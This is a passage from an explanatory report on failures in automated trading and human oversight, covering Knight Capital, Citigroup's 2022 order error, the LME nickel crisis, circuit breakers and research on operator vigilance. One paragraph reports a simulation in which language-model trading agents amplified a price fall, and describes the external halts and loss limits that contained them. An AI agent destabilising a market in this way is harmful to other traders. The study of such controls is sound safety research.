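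Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading programme that NYSE was about to start. The code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

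The first sign came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff therefore had 89 minutes to intervene, enough time for someone who understood one of the emails to take the router offline.

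Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders because the old function no longer had a working counter. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit when the market opened. The account would have passed that limit in less than a second if the unwanted positions had grown evenly and all appeared there. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

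Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff detected the problem early, but technicians left the router trading while they looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Spread evenly over 45 minutes, Knight's $460 million loss comes to about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. It would also have left Knight with a much smaller position to dispose of. The first five minutes may have cost less than the average, because the failed repair made matters worse partway through, but they may also have been especially busy. The SEC's order has no minute-by-minute figures.

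One trading group at Knight already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no such control. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not broadly check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

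### More alerts than people can examine

Knight's 97 emails averaged about one every 55 seconds, which one person could have read. Examining an alert takes longer than reading it. If an operations desk receives 40 alerts an hour and each takes three minutes to examine, that makes 120 minutes of work every hour, which would occupy two people full time.

Two people are still too few because alerts arrive unevenly. When several arrive together, some must wait, and staff with no spare time never catch up. A standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the delay if alerts arrive at random and take varying times to examine, with an average of three minutes. With three people on the desk, 44 per cent of alerts have to wait, and the average delay across all alerts is 80 seconds. With four people, 17 per cent have to wait, and the average delay is 16 seconds.

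This delay counts toward the detection time. With three people on duty, a one-minute window would run out before anyone looked at an average alert.

A serious failure also produces many alerts at once. When trading in 84 securities paused at NYSE's open in January 2023, one person spending three minutes on each would have needed more than four hours. Staff need to recognise quickly that a single fault caused them all. An exchange can reduce the load by grouping related alerts or raising the alert threshold, but a higher threshold also hides some early signs, leaving staff less time to intervene.

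### How the automatic controls work

Exchanges that use price bands check each order against a reference price before it trades, and can reject orders that stray too far from it. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) describes two other responses used by Euronext, which runs several European exchanges. Suppose the reference price is €100, the band is 5 per cent, and someone offers to sell 10,000 shares at any price, but buyers want only 6,000 at €95 or more. Euronext's trading engine can sell the 6,000 shares and continue trading, or it can halt trading in the share and restart it with an auction.

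Circuit breakers stop trading in a share or a whole market. South Korea's main market provides a recent example, with rules that UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) takes from The Rio Times:

1. Software compares the KOSPI share index with its closing value the day before.
2. If the index has fallen at least 8 per cent and stays there for a minute, the software halts trading.
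3. For 20 minutes, traders can cancel orders but cannot submit new ones.
4. A ten-minute auction follows, and then continuous trading resumes.

Further thresholds apply at 15 per cent and at 20 per cent, when the market closes for the day. According to the market-research service Octagon AI, the US thresholds are 7, 13 and 20 per cent, and trading halts for 15 minutes at the lower two.

Korea also has a milder control called a sidecar, which suspends computer-driven sell orders for five minutes while other trading continues. On 7 July 2026 the sidecar took effect at 10:23 a.m. and the full circuit breaker at 1:51 p.m., according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). Anyone who took the sidecar as a warning had almost three and a half hours to prepare.

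A kill switch blocks new orders from one trader and cancels that trader's waiting orders. Either a person presses it or software triggers it when the trader's losses, positions or orders pass a limit.

A kill switch does not undo completed trades. If Knight's positions had grown at a steady rate, a kill switch used after five minutes would still have left the firm with about $740 million in positions, and people would have had to decide how quickly to close them out. A control that closed positions automatically could push the price further.

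*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) shows the danger in a simulated market where AI agents based on language models trade. In one test, the agents sold near the end of a large sell program and pushed the price from about $91 to $82. The paper then added a fast, rule-based halt outside the language model and a limit that made an agent stop trading after losing 3 per cent of a full position. With these changes, the price stayed within 20 cents of its path in a market without the agents. The limit worked because it stopped an agent from trading without making it sell.

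### Choosing the threshold

Someone had to decide that Korea's market would halt after falling 8 per cent, rather than 6 or 10. People can make this choice slowly and consult past data and colleagues, whereas the clerk has too little time to intervene. But they have to choose before they know what will go wrong.

Knight's router had a price control that should have blocked orders more than 9.5 per cent away from the market. It could not catch a large number of orders at ordinary prices. It also did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss.

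A tight threshold also interrupts trading more often in calm markets. In the simulation, the fast halt stopped 400 agents running on the model DeepSeek an average of 0.6 times per calm hour when it reacted to moves of three standard deviations, a measure of how unusual a move is. At five standard deviations, it stopped them 0.2 times. With agents running on Gemini, which moved the price more, the averages were 2.4 and 1.5. The wider setting interrupts less trading but gives less protection in a real shock. These rates apply only to the simulated market, but any operator of such a control faces the same choice.

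After the Flash Crash on 6 May, officials had to work out which trades to cancel. Within two weeks, the stock exchanges proposed a threshold for acting earlier. Trading in any S&P 500 share would pause automatically for five minutes if its price moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes. The SEC's chair said the pause would allow time to attract more buyers and sellers and establish a reasonable price.

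Staff can sometimes override a preset threshold by switching the control off on the day, as London Metal Exchange staff did with price bands in March 2022.

### Do halts calm a market or only delay a crash?

Critics of circuit breakers argue that a pause only delays a crash, because people who wanted to sell before the pause will still want to sell afterwards. A halt may even bring the crash forward if traders rush to sell before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect.

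*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case for the magnet effect. It compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. As prices in the model approached the threshold, volatility rose sharply and trading surged, which made a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of real market data supported these predictions. The breaker also generally lowered prices, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the research. In the model, breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall.

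Evidence from China is also unfavourable. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the breakers of January 2016 failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines shares approaching their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold when the index came within 3 per cent of triggering a market-wide halt, although the data came from only a small group of shares.

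Research on price limits for single shares is more divided. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes earlier work that found a magnet effect in Tehran, especially among institutional investors. It also describes work that found limits on price falls worked quite well, with no sign that volatility spilled over afterwards.

The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that circuit breakers, which halt trading, work in the United States. The federation is the exchanges' trade body and its members operate circuit breakers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The paper also reports that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in one share. This finding probably deserves more trust because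 it is less convenient for the exchanges.

All these studies face the problem that trading halts happen on days that are already going badly, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without one. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) studies halts that immediately follow economic announcements and shows that the rules for triggering a halt make it harder to estimate how much the news itself moved prices.

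*Critical Market Crashes* finds that large market falls often build up over several days, and a trading halt of a few minutes can do little to stop them. It also points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses in that year's crash, though the comparison is crude because these countries differed from others in many ways.

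South Korea's experience in 2026 fits this view. The KOSPI's halt on 7 July was its sixth of the year and only the twelfth in the exchange's history. By 29 July there had been eight that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Investors were selling semiconductor shares that day because they doubted technology companies' heavy spending on AI, and a 20-minute halt gave them no reason to change their minds.

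The critics' objection is therefore strongest when sellers have a lasting reason to sell. It is weaker when a program malfunctions or buyers are briefly missing, because a pause gives buyers time to return. The E-mini's recovery after a five-second pause seems to be such a case, though the price might have recovered anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, each followed by an auction so that traders return together instead of racing one another.

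A trading halt can help the people on duty even if it only delays a crash. Twenty minutes without trading would give the overnight clerk more than twice the time she needs to find the fault and reach her manager. Five seconds would be too short for her, although it may be enough for other traders' algorithms. A halt gives extra time only where trading has stopped. US funds that hold Korean shares can keep trading while Seoul's market is shut, just as American shares kept falling in 2010 after trading in the E-mini had paused.

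## Do people notice when reliable automation goes wrong?

A halt gives the overnight clerk extra time only if she notices that something is wrong, and the less often the matching engine fails, the less practice she gets at noticing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this problem can get worse as machines get better. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but her argument applies wherever a person must take over when a machine fails.

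### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable. Bainbridge pointed out that designers make errors too, and that they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

Taking over an automated plant requires skill, which operators lose without practice. When experienced operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has only watched an automated plant for a long time may perform like a beginner. But when a plant needs someone to take over, something is probably wrong with it, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

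Knowledge also fades. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would lack this experience. The traders Borch and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry about leaving algorithms they had written with a night shift that didn't write them.

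An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

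Bainbridge's last argument is that when a computer makes decisions faster than people and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. People can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if their judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it may also be too poor to assess them. She called monitoring such a computer an impossible task, which seems too strong. The clerk could never match a million orders herself, but she can see that a large company's shares should not be trading at a cent. The argument is more convincing for small errors, such as a slightly wrong price.

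Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill. Running the plant manually would also have kept the operators in practice.

### Two hours at Mackworth's clock

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from research that began in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched, so the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

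Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps. Occasionally it made a double step, which they had to report. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, with at least half of the eventual loss occurring in the first 15 minutes.

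A person who misses a signal may not have seen it, or may have seen something and not been sure enough to report it. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It uses the hit rate *H*, which is the share of real signals a person reports, and the false alarm rate *F*, which is the share of harmless events they report by mistake. The person's sensitivity, *d′*, is

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose the clerk starts her shift by reporting 84 per cent of faults and 16 per cent of harmless events. The two *z* values are 1 and −1, so *d′* is 2. An hour later she reports only 50 per cent of faults, but also only 2 per cent of harmless events. The values are now 0 and −2, and *d′* is still 2. She can tell a fault from a harmless event as well as before, but she wants stronger evidence before she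 reports one.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that many studies found this kind of shift. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to make out. People may become more cautious because they have learned how rare the signals are. A clerk who must write a report after every halt has a further reason for caution. Keeping her alert would do little to reduce that caution, but giving her an easy way to raise a doubt without halting the market might help.

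A trading desk has many displays, and the evidence is mixed on whether people's performance declines over time in such complex tasks. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources of signals, it declined little or not at all over several hours, although people still missed some signals.

### When the machine is usually right

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who, unlike Mackworth's participants, had a machine to rely on. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten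 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one.

The same laboratory had described a similar experiment with 24 adults in more detail (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992). Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the automated routine caught 14 of them at high reliability and 9 at low reliability. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to respond.

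After 40 minutes, people with the variable routine were catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed. People with the constant routine caught far fewer, and whether that routine was constantly good or constantly poor made no significant difference. When the experimenters turned the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

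In this experiment, people checked less because the routine performed consistently, whether or not it performed well. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed opinion of a machine early on if it always behaves the same way. However, the groups were small, and participants had competing instructions. They knew that the routine could fail and that they had to supervise it, but the experimenters had also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

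These other tasks seem to matter a lot. When people in the 1993 research only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A clerk who also answers the telephone may therefore be more prone to complacency than one who only monitors the system. But the failures in these experiments came every few minutes, so the result does not show that a clerk with only that job would stay attentive through months of quiet nights.

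Complacency does not appear in every experiment. In one air traffic control simulation, people with a computer aid detected problems no less efficiently than people without one. In a later simulation with experienced controllers, considerably fewer noticed a conflict between two aircraft when their aid had failed than when they worked manually.

Checking a reliable machine less often can also be sensible. Suppose a system catches 99 of every 100 faults, and a complacent watcher catches three in ten of the rest. Together they let through 0.7 faults in every 100. If the system catches only 90, and an attentive watcher catches nine in ten of the rest, they let through one. An exchange should prefer the first arrangement but not count the watcher as a strong second safeguard, because she will be of little help if the system stops catching faults.

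### Taking over after a failure

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people who made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. When the system failed, people who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than those who had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from working through information to passively receiving it.

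A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and generally reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. Matching engines and trading algorithms are well past that point because they also carry out the actions.

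Short periods of automation seem to do less damage. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between doing a task by hand and leaving it to the computer, ten minutes at a time. They showed no lasting loss when they took the task back, though ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade. While the computer was in control, they noticed only half of the lapses deliberately introduced into its steering, 40 per cent of those in monitoring and 25 per cent of those in fuel management. Each figure comes from a group of six people.

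Experiments like these can show when attention falls and which changes raise it again, but not how often a professional desk would miss a real fault. Many participants had no professional experience, and nobody lost money if they missed a malfunction. Professionals may do better. In one experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more failures than non-pilots, although they became complacent too.

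People on real trading desks may also do worse at noticing failures, because failures there are rarer. In the 1992 experiment, even the more reliable routine missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, which would come to 96 in an eight-hour shift, while a trading desk may go months without a serious failure. An experiment that lasts an hour or two also can't test Bainbridge's claim that operators lose their skills over years.

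### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had automatic limits and two monitoring teams when one of its traders entered an order more than 7,000 times too large. Two British regulators, the FCA and the PRA, each fined the firm and published their findings in a *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

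The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. A tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked one field, which should have shown the basket's value. Its price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. It multiplied this by 58 million units and showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

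At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click, without reading the whole list. One of these concerned the basket's total value but could not display it because the price data was missing. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

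| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected part on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm sold some shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

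The algorithm worked as intended. It was spreading the sale over the day, so when the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1 per cent of the order it received. That was still 24 times what the trader wanted to sell. A broad index of European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Selling began at 8:56:40. Within six seconds, the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for these alerts was short-staffed because of planned leave, and had handed its duties to another desk six minutes before the trader's mistake. That desk usually monitored clients' orders. Its staff were soon answering clients' questions about the falling market. They called other desks and checked newswires for the cause, but did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own order.

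A second team was monitoring trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. It got no answer and followed up four hours later.

The trader was the first to notice the mistake, after more than ten of the nearly 14 minutes had passed. At 9:07 the trader looked at a risk screen, expecting a positive position of $1.075 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader returned to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

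Unlike the watchers, the trader knew what the position should have been. The covering desk had a list of alerts, a falling market that could have had many causes, and clients on the phone. Competing tasks of this kind made people miss failures in the 1993 experiments, but we cannot tell from the FCA's notice whether they were why the desk's staff missed the alerts.

At 8:54, the value field repeated the number the trader had typed, with a minus sign, so knowing what to expect did not help the trader. The risk screen could reveal the mistake because it calculated its figure from the trades themselves.

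A limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced one in 2013, but the London desk had none. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move. It raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent and did not review the change until after the incident.

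The covering desk had missed an important alert before. In May 2018, according to the PRA, an exchange rejected a matching pair of orders to buy and sell the same shares. The desk saw the alert for the purchase and resubmitted part of that order, but didn't see the alert for the sale until after the auction had closed. Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software did not show that the orders belonged together or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence.

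Within two weeks of the 2022 incident, Citigroup made itself less dependent on people reading warnings. It added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit on each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5 per cent.

### Which remedies have people tested?

Citigroup's new limits are consistent with Bainbridge's advice. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to any failure that unfolds in seconds. If engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Her other suggestions concern failures that leave people time to act.

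**Breaks and rotation.** Mackworth showed that people kept watch better if they worked for shorter periods, took breaks and received feedback on their performance. Amphetamines also helped in the short term. Rotation is harder where staff need to understand the current state of the market. If each new watcher needs 15 minutes to catch up, preparing for half-hour watches would take up half of a second person's time.

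**Practice with failures.** Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting automation if a firm made it fail more often to keep them alert. She cites a study in which people with a computer aid still made the decisions themselves, so checking the aid only added to their work and performance got worse.

Training sessions avoid this problem. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals had become rare. This supports including many faults in drills. But a drill can reproduce only faults that someone has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

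Training people to recognise their own over-reliance has had mixed results. In one study it made people less likely to follow bad advice from a machine, but no better at noticing problems the machine had missed. Student pilots did get better at noticing such problems after this kind of training. Adding a second person did not help in experiments with flight crews, but making people accountable for their accuracy did.

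*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically returning control to the operator as a well-established way to prevent complacency. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Nobody can match orders by hand at an exchange's speed, but staff could take turns running reopening auctions or deciding what to do about suspended orders.

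People generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, and they do better still when an alarm uses both. But an alarm also has to be right often enough for people to believe it. *Humans and Automation* reports that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, and that these alarms often occur because designers ignored how rare the real problem is. Suppose software checks a market 10,000 times a day and one check coincides with a real fault. If the software flags 99 per cent of faults and 1 per cent of harmless checks, staff will see about 100 false alarms for every real one.

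Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Citigroup's value field had the same weakness on a small scale. It showed −58,000,000, which did not alert the trader as a blank would have.

Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them how confident an AI system is in each answer. They describe a more promising design for systems that sort cases into categories. The system lists possible answers, and the list has at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, of including the correct one. If the list has only one answer, the system acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. For some tasks, people chose more accurately when they could pick only from the list. But if the only answer on a list is wrong, no one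 will see the mistake unless someone later reviews a sample of those cases.

Most of these tests took place in laboratories, and none of them shows how much a remedy would improve a professional trading desk.

People do catch errors in automated systems, and Sterz and colleagues cite several studies in which operators succeeded. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors experts too often treat variability in human performance as a problem to remove, and that few of their usual remedies would work unless people could adapt. The Citigroup trader who made the original mistake noticed it before either of the two monitoring teams did. Regulators investigated because the correction came late. If the trader had read the total in the final window and not clicked "OK", there would have been no sale and probably no public record of the catch. Published accounts of failures therefore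 overstate how often people miss them, though these accounts don't show by how much.

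## What happened when the people on duty could not decide?

Citigroup's monitoring teams missed the signs of trouble. Eight weeks earlier, the people on duty at the London Metal Exchange (LME) could see that prices were moving wildly, but they had no power to halt the market, and everyone who did was off duty.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's largest market for industrial metals. It mainly trades futures, which are agreements to buy or sell metal on a later date at a price fixed now. The price of its busiest nickel contract, for delivery in three months, more than tripled between 4 and 8 March 2022. The main account of the exchange's role is the Final Notice that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued in March 2025, when it fined the LME £9.2 million. This was the FCA's first enforcement action against a British exchange. The LME accepted the findings and received a 30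 per cent discount for settling early.

### The night desk

The LME's electronic platform ran from 1 a.m. to 7 p.m. London time. Only the trading operations desk watched the market in real time. The desk had about 20 people in London, but for seven trading hours a day the exchange relied on staff in Hong Kong, usually two people and sometimes one.

The Hong Kong staff could adjust the narrow price band, which limited the gap between one trade and the next, and the wide band, which limited how far the price could move in an hour. The staff could not suspend the market or declare it disorderly, which roughly means that trading no longer produces reliable prices. Only senior managers could do either, and they were all in London, although the desk had telephone numbers for managers who could take an emergency call.

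Since at least March 2021, the desk had sometimes switched off the bands when tin and copper prices moved too fast for staff to adjust the bands by hand. No written policy mentioned this practice. In October 2021, the desk warned in an incident report that switching off the bands exposed the market to typing errors and faulty algorithms. The exchange planned improvements as part of a new trading platform but had no firm date for them, and the practice continued.

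The LME had missed another chance to discover the problem in January 2021, when outside reviewers told it that its bands would do little to restrain a volatile market. The exchange replied that the reviewers did not know about the wide band. Their ignorance was understandable, because the LME had barely described that band in its own manuals and had never told traders it existed. The exchange also explained how the band was designed to work, without accounting for the desk's habit of switching it off.

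### Monday 7 March

The price of nickel had been rising since Russia invaded Ukraine in February, because traders feared that sanctions would interrupt Russian supplies. Some traders held large short positions, meaning they had sold nickel for future delivery and would lose money if the price rose. As such losses grow, the clearing house issues margin calls, or demands for cash, to the LME's member firms, which issue their own to their clients. A trader who cannot pay may have to buy back the contracts, which raises the price and leads to more margin calls, a spiral known as a short squeeze.

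The market opened on Monday at just under $30,000 a tonne, and the price soon hit the wide band, which had never before restrained trading in any metal. The Hong Kong desk raised the band's limit in steps from $2,350 to $6,000. Shanghai's futures exchange had already suspended its own nickel contract after a 12 per cent rise, and the desk asked colleagues in London whether the LME should consider a circuit breaker too. They replied that they believed the LME did not use circuit breakers. The desk was also reluctant to switch the bands off, because it couldn't tell whether some of the very high prices were errors. The London colleagues said that switching off the bands would be fine.

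The junior staff had therefore raised the idea of a halt about a day before their managers ordered one.

By early afternoon the price had passed $46,000. The clearing house had called for a record $5.1 billion that morning, and several member firms had paid late. At 4 p.m. a committee with the power to intervene met to discuss the market. It considered limiting the price of the three-month contract but decided the idea needed more work. That evening a board member assured a worried member firm that the exchange would monitor the market closely the next day and could stop trading. The exchange told the FCA that it would assess the situation between 8 and 9 a.m.

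Nobody told the Hong Kong desk about these discussions. In the handover email, London staff explained that their desk had switched off the nickel bands several times that day and warned that "it could happen all over again on most metals".

### Tuesday 8 March

| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | The market opens at about $50,000 |
| 2:54 | With the price at $53,980, the desk emails mailboxes that nobody reads overnight |
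| 3:38 | The desk tells managers by email that it has widened the narrow band from $470 to $540 |
| 4:49 | The price reaches $60,000 and the desk switches off both bands |
| 5:04 | The desk emails trading operations managers to say so |
| About 5:30 | A board member wakes and sees the price on his phone |
| 5:44 | The price passes $70,000 |
| 6:07 | The board member messages senior colleagues that the exchange should suspend nickel |
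| 6:08 | The price peaks at $101,365 |
| 6:33 | The price has fallen to $80,010 |
| 7:30 | Managers meet and decide to suspend trading |
| 8:15 | The exchange suspends trading |

The first senior manager to learn of the price found out from another company's app, 41 minutes after the desk switched off the bands. He messaged his colleagues 37 minutes later, after speaking to a member firm that expected to default. The price peaked one minute after his message, and the exchange suspended trading 128 minutes after the message. The market ran without its automatic protection for 3 hours and 26 minutes, while the price took only 79 minutes to rise from $60,000 to its peak.

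Some of the delay after 6:07 was deliberate, because managers were aiming to suspend trading before margin calls fell due at 9 a.m. A faster decision would have prevented two more hours of trades that the exchange later cancelled, though not the peak.

### What the desk was missing

The desk was paying attention, so automation complacency does not explain what happened. It adjusted the bands, sent out price alerts and answered traders who complained that the system was rejecting their orders. At 3:38 one of the staff suggested adding an extra-wide setting so that the desk could avoid switching the bands off.

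Staff could see the price but did not know how it was affecting the member firms. Nobody had briefed them on the margin calls or told them that a committee had discussed intervening. They emailed their warnings to people who were asleep.

The exchange had trained the people on duty to recognise erroneous trades, rogue algorithms and technical faults, but never to treat an extreme price move as a sign of disorder in itself. They understood their job as letting genuine orders through. One of them told the FCA that whether the price kept rising was "decided by the market, decided by the traders, not... us".

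This misunderstanding also explains why nobody called a manager. The LME's procedure required staff to tell a manager immediately if they saw a situation that might warrant a halt, but they didn't know that a rising price could be one. A manager told the FCA that the guidance on when to call was deliberately loose, so that experienced staff could use their judgement. That would have been reasonable if the staff had known what their managers were worried about.

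The staff could not suspend the market, but they could have woken someone who could. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had some causal power but too little epistemic access to know that they should use it. Responsibility was also divided in the way Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about. The desk knew that the bands were off, and senior managers knew that member firms were close to default, but nobody knew both.

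It might have helped if the handover email had asked Hong Kong to telephone managers once nickel was 20 per cent above the previous evening's price. At 6:55 a.m. the board member suggested suspending trading if the price was still at least that high at 7:30. It had already passed that level by 4:42, before the desk switched off the bands, so the call would have come by then. Managers would still have had to decide faster than they did, because a halt 128 minutes after a 4:42 call would have come at 6:50, well after the peak.

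This case shows that attentive staff can fail to use a working escalation route. Training, briefing and a clear instruction to call were all missing that night, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone which mattered most.

### Switching off the protection

The desk's most consequential decision was to switch off the automatic controls. Because of a technical limitation, staff could not switch off the narrow band without switching off the wide one. From 2:54 to 4:42 the price rose at an average of about $3,300 an hour, well within the wide band's $6,000 limit, so the narrow band was probably rejecting most of the orders that traders complained about. To let those orders through, staff switched off both bands, which removed the only limit on how far the price could move in an hour.

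Price gaps between successive trades, which had been at most $540, then grew to thousands of dollars. At 6:04 the price jumped by $5,300 between two trades eight seconds apart.

Senior managers did not learn until about 9 March that the bands had been off that morning. They could have suspected it at the time, because the price had risen much faster than the bands should have allowed. The FCA found that nobody had questioned this on Monday either, when nickel was up more than 60 per cent.

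The FCA asked the LME for details of the bands on 6 April but had to wait until 19 May for an answer. The exchange had not kept a reliable record of the settings and had to piece one together afterwards. The FCA accepted that the exchange did not mislead it deliberately.

### Would the bands have prevented the crisis?

In its response to the fine, the London Metal Exchange conceded that the way it had operated the bands made its price rise more quickly. It also stressed that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the underlying disorder.

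If the desk had kept the wide band at $6,000 an hour and the price had risen at that limit from 4:49, it would have reached about $68,000 by 6:08, a third less than the actual peak. By 8:15 it would have reached about $80,600, close to the price at which trading stopped. Even the original limit of $2,350 an hour would have allowed a rise of more than $42,000 in an 18-hour trading day. The bands could give managers more time by slowing a squeeze, but someone still had to use that time to act.

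The London Metal Exchange (LME) commissioned an independent review from the consultancy Oliver Wyman and published it with a reply, *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023). Most of the 40 market participants who gave Oliver Wyman interviews or written input thought weak volatility controls were a key cause of the crisis. A few believed better controls could have avoided it altogether, while some expected the price would have risen just as far, but more slowly. Oliver Wyman thought longer halts would have helped most, because traders could have used the time to raise cash or find someone willing to sell.

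The review did not cover the exchange's decision-making. Oliver Wyman reported that the bands "did not ultimately stop the run-up in prices" but did not mention that staff had switched them off, so a reader could easily have concluded that the bands had failed while switched on.

### Why managers waited on Monday

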